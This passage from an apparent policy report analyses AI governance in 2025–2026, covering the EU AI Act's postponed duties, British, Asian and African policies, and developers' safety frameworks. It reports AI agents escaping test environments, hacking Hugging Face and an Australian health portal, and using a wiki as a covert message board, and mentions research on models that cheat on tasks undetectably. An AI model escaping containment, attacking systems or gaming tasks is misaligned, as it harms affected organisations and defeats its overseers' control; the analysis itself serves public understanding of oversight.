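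In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It did so mainly because the European standards bodies were unlikely to finish the necessary standards before late 2026, after the duties were due to start, and because the package as a whole would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Parliament and the member states agreed to the delay but restored some duties the Commission had wanted to drop and added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent.

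The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The AKOS list of dates, from Slovenia's communications regulator, and the lawyers' summaries give this timetable:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: Commission's powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
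| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns companies against reading the postponement as a broad pause, and for general-purpose models it clearly isn't one. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the Omnibus even expands the AI Office's enforcement role.

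The better of the Commission's two arguments is that the standards are missing. Without them, the company in Lyon would have to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means for a hiring tool, and a wrong guess would harm a small company more than it would harm Microsoft. But the Commission had an alternative to postponement. Article 41 of the Act lets it issue its own "common specifications" when standards are late, as the University of Turku comparison points out. The same comparison reports complaints that the standards bodies are opaque and that large technology companies may capture them, so the bodies' timetable is a poor reason to delay a law.

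The cost argument is weaker. The €5 billion in savings covers the whole package, which also amends data protection and cybersecurity law, and is spread over several years and all EU businesses. It counts the savings from avoided paperwork but not any harm the paperwork might have prevented. Von der Leyen told French employers in August 2026 that European businesses were already adopting AI "at a similar pace to their American competitors", according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). Her remark fits badly with the idea that regulation was slowing adoption, although the high-risk duties had not yet begun to slow it.

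The second part of the University of Turku comparison warns that the delay may leave citizens less protected during a critical period of deployment. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply to hiring tools, but an applicant usually cannot tell why a program ranked her low, and the postponed duties on logs and documentation would have helped her find out. The Act also generally exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A seller therefore has some reason to release its tool before December 2027.

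### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has graduated powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German guide to these powers, adds that the Commission can fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a recall, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that then become binding.

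The Commission used its power to request information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding.

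By then security incidents involving AI models had become a more urgent problem for the Commission. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order", and mentioned the power to recall models. His claim that the Act was "fully enforced" was an overstatement, since the EU had postponed the high-risk duties seven weeks earlier and the Commission had so far only asked questions.

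The Commission is also trying to rely less on what developers tell it. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments, and KIberblick reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers at AI companies. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were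 doing.

Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings against both, possibly not until January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

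Any such case will depend on a legal question that the drafters probably did not foresee. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official said, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

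The official's reading makes practical sense, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale, but it has less support in the text. A developer places a model on the market by offering it to customers, and the attack on Hugging Face was not such an offer. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That argument works best if the model was already on the European market, because the duty would then have begun. For a model that the developer has never released, the exemption looks strong.

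If the Commission loses, European law will have the same gap as the Chinese rules on generative AI, which exempt internal use. A dangerous new ability first appears inside the developer's own systems, and a law about products would not apply until release, perhaps months later.

### What EU leaders said about slowing down

In September 2026, after the heads of several American developers had called for a slower pace, von der Leyen endorsed the idea in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She said the chief executives of the most advanced companies were telling Europe "to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help to build their successors. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) describes this as support for a pause, though her own phrase, "pace the frontier", is milder. She promised to invite the main developers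 to discuss how Europe could support their efforts, which would leave the initiative with the companies. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) observes that she announced partnerships and a meeting in response to the hacking danger she described.

Von der Leyen wanted faster AI adoption. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its summary of her speech, promises initiatives on industrial AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, and defence and space. Faster adoption is compatible with slower frontier development, and the combination suits a continent that builds few frontier models. Von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it, so it would lose less from a slowdown than the United States would.

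*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collects reactions to the speech. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed von der Leyen's directness but wanted clear red lines and an explanation of what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing the rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with industry to weaken digital rules. His criticism is fair for high-risk systems but less so for frontier models, because the Omnibus left the duties for those models in place.

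Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided, and that sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside the EU. The objection is strong for training but weaker for release, because American companies want European customers and the Commission can shut a model out of the market. That threat might influence development too, but no EU leader has proposed using it that way.

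The heads of government held their first strategic debate on AI in Dublin on 13 November. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reports that von der Leyen had earlier listed the subjects, including the possibility of AI escaping control. The leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned of that danger, and from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) describes a discussion of investment, dependence on foreign suppliers, wider use of AI and international safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that von der Leyen put the investment needed for "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more. The leaders took no decision on pace and will return to AI in February 2027.

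### Law on paper and law applied

On the five-step scale, the duties for general-purpose models are at level 4. They include a legal duty to address loss of control, which neither the Chinese government nor the American federal government has imposed. The Commission's requests for information are a first move towards level 5, but by December 2026 it had not found any developer in breach, ordered a change to a model or fined anyone under these rules. It does fine American companies under other laws, including Google, which it fined a total of €890 million in July 2026. The threat of fines is therefore credible, even though President Trump accuses the EU of targeting American companies.

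Support for "pacing the frontier" is at level 1. The high-risk duties will reach level 4 in December 2027 unless the EU postpones them again. Until then, the company in Lyon can sell its ranking program without a risk management system, a log or a stop button.

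## Britain, India, other Asian states and Africa in 2025 and 2026

Most governments have no domestic frontier AI developer to regulate. Even Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, depends mainly on models that American companies own. Governments in this position can do little alone to change the pace of development. They can also lose access to a model overnight if the supplier's government withdraws it, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. Their ministers therefore talk more about getting access to AI and using it than about slowing it down.

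### From Paris to New Delhi

In February 2025, 61 countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed a statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The statement's title refers to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but its priorities also included safety. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

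Neither Britain nor the United States, whose vice president had come to Paris to talk about opportunity, signed the Paris statement. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports Britain's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity". The complaint was fair, since the statement was non-binding, but Britain had signed the equally non-binding Bletchley Declaration at a summit it hosted 15 months earlier.

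India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). This time the United States, Britain and China all signed the New Delhi Declaration. Russia and Ukraine also signed, as did Iran and Israel. By 24 February the list of signatories had grown to 91 countries and organisations (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

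The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not use the words "safe", "safety" or "risk", or mention frontier models or human control. One of its seven themes is "secure and trusted AI", under which the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text. Most of the declaration concerns skills, affordable computing, scientific research and "wide-scale adoption", so it addresses pace only in terms of adoption.

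Leaving out safety probably made it easier for the United States to sign, but India had its own reasons for the change. The Week says the earlier summits concentrated on frontier risks and guardrails, while India widened the discussion to development. A government whose rural clinics lack doctors can reasonably worry more about getting no AI than about getting it too soon. However, the declaration gives such a government little to rely on, because its charter on wider access to AI is non-binding, the signatories only "take note" of it, and no country or company has to share chips or models.

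### Britain's institute and its access to models

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the official statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

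The name change affected work on discrimination more than work on frontier models. The institute has since published research on models that "cheat" by breaking the rules of a task, and found that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

British ministers often use "control" to mean national independence or bargaining power. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), Kyle's successor said Britain was "in a race for the future". Three months later her department, DSIT, called for more national control in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, likewise argued in October that a state without meaningful control over the technology it depends on leaves its people without control too. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes him as calling this "also a question of democratic power".

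Britain's main source of influence is the institute's testing, which relies on developers' consent. Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was asked about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from such models. By 12 October the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

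Britain can therefore test a model only if the developer and, in practice, the American government agree. If the institute finds something alarming, it can warn the developer and British ministers, but it has no power to delay the release.

### The AI bill that has not arrived

Lawyers had expected a dedicated AI bill from the Labour government elected in 2024, but none had appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Ministers preferred "robust regulation at the point of use", as Narayan put it in May in an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under this approach, the data protection regulator deals with personal data, the financial regulator with banks, and so on. This works reasonably well for a biased credit model, but it leaves nobody responsible for a model that breaks out of a test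 in California.

In a speech in October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, pointed out to ITPro that the speech contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers.

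A week later the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services such as hospitals and power companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as understanding how AI incidents occur and preventing a repeat, with secondary legislation to follow. Commentators disagree about how far it reaches:

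- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.
- Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that it only lets the government gather information once an agent has caused an incident through a "loss of oversight or control". Near misses would stay voluntary to report. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

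Both could turn out to be right, because much depends on the later regulations. The power to question an American developer is also much less useful than the power to compel answers.

The British government rejected a proposal from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, for an emergency "kill switch". TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports the government's reasoning that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. This is a good argument against a national switch, but it does not apply to a hospital that needs to cut off one misbehaving agent. For that, the article recommends knowing which passwords and networks each agent can use and being able to revoke that access separately.

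Members of Parliament have gone further than ministers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. Its definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers systems that could seriously damage British security by displacing or subverting "relevant human authorities". The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors" to such systems, which makes it one of the few British proposals aimed at the pace of development. It has no government support and little chance of passing.

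In November, a Commons committee called for a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training as well as block a release. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that they set different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal right of access to models. The committee also expects safeguards to help adoption, because small firms will be more willing to buy AI they can trust.

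Burnham gave his answer on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and his worry that AI may soon improve itself with little human involvement. He proposed four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
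3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

The first guardrail combines obedience to instructions with the ability to intervene, but does not say who "we" are. None of the four guardrails limits how fast anyone trains a model. Burnham had the institute publish a letter in which it called itself "highly uncertain" about the speed of progress but warned that capabilities could outpace human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

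Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree these points that November as a "Manchester Compact". He puts this agreement ahead of a British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he conceded some safeguards may have to start earlier. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

The argument for this order is that most developers are abroad and would find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. But the European Union imposed duties on the same companies without waiting for a treaty, and most of them still sell there. Britain is a smaller market and has more reason to fear that companies would withdraw. Even without a treaty, it could at least make the existing testing agreements a legal condition of selling a frontier model in Britain.

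### India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

India's technology ministry published its voluntary AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. One of their principles, "innovation over restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution, but only when other things are equal. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the guidelines as a light-touch plan for coordinating public bodies, with proposals for an AI safety institute and a database of incidents.

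Binding duties in India come mainly from data protection law. The government issued detailed rules under that law in the same month and is introducing them in phases. It has also funded access to computing power through a public scheme, which by March 2026 reported having more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. An Indian start-up that uses them depends less on an American cloud company but still depends on the chipmaker.

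Japan has a statute but relies on persuasion almost as much as India does. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, provides for a national plan and support for research. The Act aims to promote AI, which Japanese policy treats as a way to raise productivity while the population ages. The government can publicise noncompliance, which may influence a Japanese bank that values its reputation, but an overseas developer with few Japanese customers could probably ignore the publicity.

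South Korea has gone furthest of the four. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, separates "high-impact" AI from "high-performance" AI. High-impact AI is AI of any size used in sensitive fields, such as medical care or hiring. High-performance AI is defined partly by training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as in California's law. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Few Korean models, if any, are likely to have crossed it, so this part of the law applies mostly to foreign companies.

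The Act also requires some foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea. A country that imports its AI needs someone within its jurisdiction to answer questions and receive penalties. The maximum fine is low, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

Singapore has written more practical guidance than the others and made none of it compulsory. A company there can use AI Verify, a set of tests and report templates, to support its claims about a system. In January 2026 the government issued a separate framework for AI agents, well before most countries had one. Voluntary guidance is quick to update, which is valuable when the technology changes every few months. But a customer harmed by a company that ignored the guidance would have to seek a remedy under Singapore's existing laws.

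### Scoring eight sets of policies

Prabhakar and colleagues built a scoring framework to compare policies as different as these, designing it around China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. It assesses all of a government's official AI policies together, as they stood on a stated date. For South Korea, these include the AI Basic Act and the data protection law, which gives people rights over automated decisions.

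The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social benefit. An assessor breaks each criterion into smaller questions and scores each from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a fully specified one), citing the text that justifies the score. Unless the assessor announces other weights in advance, the overall score is the plain average of the five category scores:

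S = 0.2 × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

A hypothetical country that scored 2 for safety and 4.5 in each of the four other categories would have a total of 0.2 × (2 + 18), or 4.0, which the scale describes as "substantial". Strong industrial policy can therefore hide weak safety policy in the total. Prabhakar and colleagues recognise this problem and ask assessors to report each category separately. Human oversight is one of five criteria in its category, so it counts for only 4 per cent of the total, the same as economic growth.

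The framework measures written policy, so South Korea would get credit for provisions on fines that the government has promised not to enforce yet.

### Thirteen African strategies and 35 statements

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, argued for faster AI adoption in 2026, saying "Our slumber worries me more than AI". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a July 2026 study of how African governments present AI, opens with this quote. It covers the strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union, and 35 public statements that ten countries and the Union made between 2023 and 2026. Two researchers read each document in full and graded it by hand because the collection was too small and varied for software.

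All 14 strategies scored high for their emphasis on development. In the speeches only Morocco scored lower, at medium. The grades for attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
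| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

The study sorts the speakers into three groups. "Development Champions" (Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia) present AI mainly as a source of growth. "Governance Advocates" (Kenya, Morocco, South Africa and the African Union) put more weight on ethics and regulation. "Strategic Balancers" (Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) combine large ambitions with serious discussion of risk. The groups match the safety grades exactly, so they add little information beyond the grades.

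Nine countries appear in both columns. In four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), the speeches give less attention to safety than the strategy does. South Africa is the only one where the speeches give it more. Leaders may save the cautious passages for documents that few voters read. But the grades for speeches are based on 35 statements from 11 speakers, about three each, so one speech at an investment conference could change a country's grade.

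When African governments do discuss safety, they mostly focus on disinformation, privacy, biased systems, cybercrime and lost jobs, which the study calls "proximate" risks. It finds little discussion of "structural" risks, such as a few companies gaining too much power or people losing oversight of advanced systems. Kenya is a partial exception because its strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms.

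One explanation is that poor countries treat safety as a luxury and postpone it. The study partly accepts this, but objects that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already doing harm in Africa, and that a country which builds its public services on someone else's systems now will find those systems hard to replace later. It also offers the simpler explanation that a faked recording of a candidate has an obvious victim and fits existing law, while dependence on foreign AI has no obvious victim and does not fit existing law.

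By its own account, the study measures presentation rather than implementation, and its sample makes Africa look better than it is, because most African states have no AI strategy. A low grade also does not show that a government is careless, since its data protection office may be doing good work that ministers don't mention in speeches.

### Can these states leave frontier risk to others?

There is a sensible argument that countries with fewer resources can leave the safety of frontier models to the major powers. A health ministry in Lusaka cannot inspect a model in San Francisco, and its few engineers are probably more useful keeping patient records secure. The United States, China and the European Union have more staff, more information and more influence over developers. If they make frontier models safe, countries that spent nothing on the effort also benefit.

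In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Australia, which has no frontier developers, had already used the international channels open to such countries. It had signed the summit texts at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and set up its own AI Safety Institute on the voluntary British model, as ITPro's *Reports* notes. None of those texts required OpenAI to let the Australian government examine the agent beforehand or gave officials a way to stop it. The inquiry that followed can establish how the agent got in only after the breach has happened.

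The breach suggests that a country can face risks from frontier AI without choosing to adopt it, because an agent can reach any system connected to the internet, wherever the agent's developer is based. Narayan told his London audience that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". Burnham has since said that AI tools appear to have enabled an attack on Britain's welfare department, though investigators have not established who was responsible.

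Australia did not necessarily need its own frontier law. Better security on the portal might have kept the agent out, and would also help against human criminals. One breach is also weak evidence of whether AI will escape human control on a larger scale. Smaller states can reasonably leave the study of new training methods to others, but they still have to defend their own systems and need a right to get information quickly from developers whose agents enter those systems.

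Few countries can secure that right alone. Neighbouring countries could, for example, follow South Korea's model and jointly ask for a local representative. Burnham's offer to share the British institute's expertise would help with testing, provided Washington and the developers continue to give the institute access. But testing abroad may miss local problems. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* cites research that found safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably for African languages and conditions, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

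### Commitment levels in December 2026

| Party | Strongest commitment on safety or control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and New Delhi signatories | Joint statements without duties | 1 |
| Britain | Testing by agreement with developers; a clause on AI incidents still before Parliament | 2 |
| India | Voluntary guidelines, beside binding data protection rules | 2 |
| Singapore | Detailed voluntary frameworks and tests | 2 |
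| Australia | Safety institute on the voluntary British model | 2 |
| Japan | Statute that relies on requests and publicity | 4, without penalties |
| South Korea | Duties for high-impact and high-performance AI | 4, with fines suspended |
| African Union and the African states studied | Strategies and speeches | Mostly 1 |

Japan's law ranks two levels above Britain's agreements, but the British institute has probably examined more frontier models before release than any Japanese official.

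## Developers' safety promises, 2023 to May 2026

Britain's institute can test frontier models only because their developers agree to it. Most other governments have even less information and rely on the companies' promises. In 2023 and 2024 the leading American developers promised to test their models, guard them against theft and, in the extreme case, not build them at all. Most then published rules for keeping these promises. By May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both rewritten their rules to account for rivals who might be less careful.

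### Why the developers wanted to keep going

OpenAI mainly argued that society adapts best to AI in small steps. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023 that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) repeats that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". The company wanted AI of roughly today's ability to "diffuse everywhere" with few new rules, and compared access to it with access to electricity and clean water. But it thought that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI comes closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

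The argument for gradual release works only if each release is a small step and people adjust to it before the next. OpenAI's own essay gives reasons to doubt this. OpenAI wrote that in a few years AI had gone from programming tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and that it expected AI to handle tasks of days or weeks soon. It also called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense", and people who haven't noticed what a model can do are not adapting to it. Gradual release is also a poor way to learn about harm that nobody can undo, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.

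Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-minded companies should be among those building it at the frontier. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company's description of this as a "calculated bet". The bet assumes that powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic, that a place at the frontier brings real influence over other developers, and that the company will stay careful while competing with them.

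Some evidence supports the second assumption. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the EU later required something similar. The first assumption is weaker, because another strong competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make the same bet. Frazier recommends some scepticism towards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, given the company's rising value. The principles Frazier draws from Amodei's January 2026 essay include evidence, humility and "surgical" regulation, but no limit on pace.

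Google DeepMind relied on thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, the company defines these as the minimum abilities a model would need to do severe harm if nobody took precautions. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This approach lets a developer move quickly while its models are weak, provided that tests can show when they are no longer weak. Anthropic found that tests often could not show this. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, stronger models had come out.

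Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 for releasing model weights openly so that more people could find faults and no small group of companies would control AI. Open release makes the world safer only if defenders gain more from the weights than attackers do. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) raises the technical objection that a developer who releases weights may find it "difficult or impossible" to pass a test of resistance to misuse, because users can retrain them.

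Meta promised to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk that the company could not reduce. But Meta counts only abilities that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched what was already available would not trigger the promise. Its framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and METR lists nothing in it on loss of control.

Microsoft and xAI disagree about how to measure danger. Microsoft describes levels of danger in words and classifies by judgement, which it thinks suits a young science. xAI prefers numerical scores, and names loss of control as one of its two main categories of risk. Pressure to meet a launch date can sway judgement, while a developer can train a model to do well on a fixed test without making it safer. xAI's document is also worded cautiously, outlining procedures that the company "may utilize".

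### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies promised to do:

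1. Have internal and external red teams look for dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that control other systems by themselves.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests.
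7. Study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could comply without testing any existing product. The September text changed the threshold to the signing company's own most powerful model. Neither version specified a test result that would stop a release. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. Trump did not undo the promises when he revoked Biden's order.

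At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This if-then commitment covered the pace of development as well as release.

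However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. A company probably can't be caught breaking its promise unless its threshold is precise.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not, including Mistral, Inflection, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

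### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more detailed safety promises. Suppose OpenAI wants to sell access to a new model that is unusually good at answering laboratory questions.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities that could lead to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "High" in the biological and chemical category if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human help once it is connected to the right equipment.

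OpenAI staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker might find a way round the refusals. Automated tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Each has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw out what it knows.

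The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for a year at a time. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. It considers all the evidence, so a high score does not automatically mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

If OpenAI rates a model High, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm and match each one with a safeguard and a way to measure how well that safeguard works. Some safeguards make the model refuse harmful requests, some catch people who misuse it, and some restrict it to customers OpenAI trusts. The company must also protect the model's weights. If the model is rated High for cyber capability, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use, such as human approval of an agent's actions,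 logs that nobody can edit, and limits on internet access.

The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI keeps control at every stage. Outsiders may test the model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it and suitable testers are available, but they cannot stop the release. This is level 3 on the five-step scale, a published procedure with a trigger and an action, although the people who must take the action would lose money by it.

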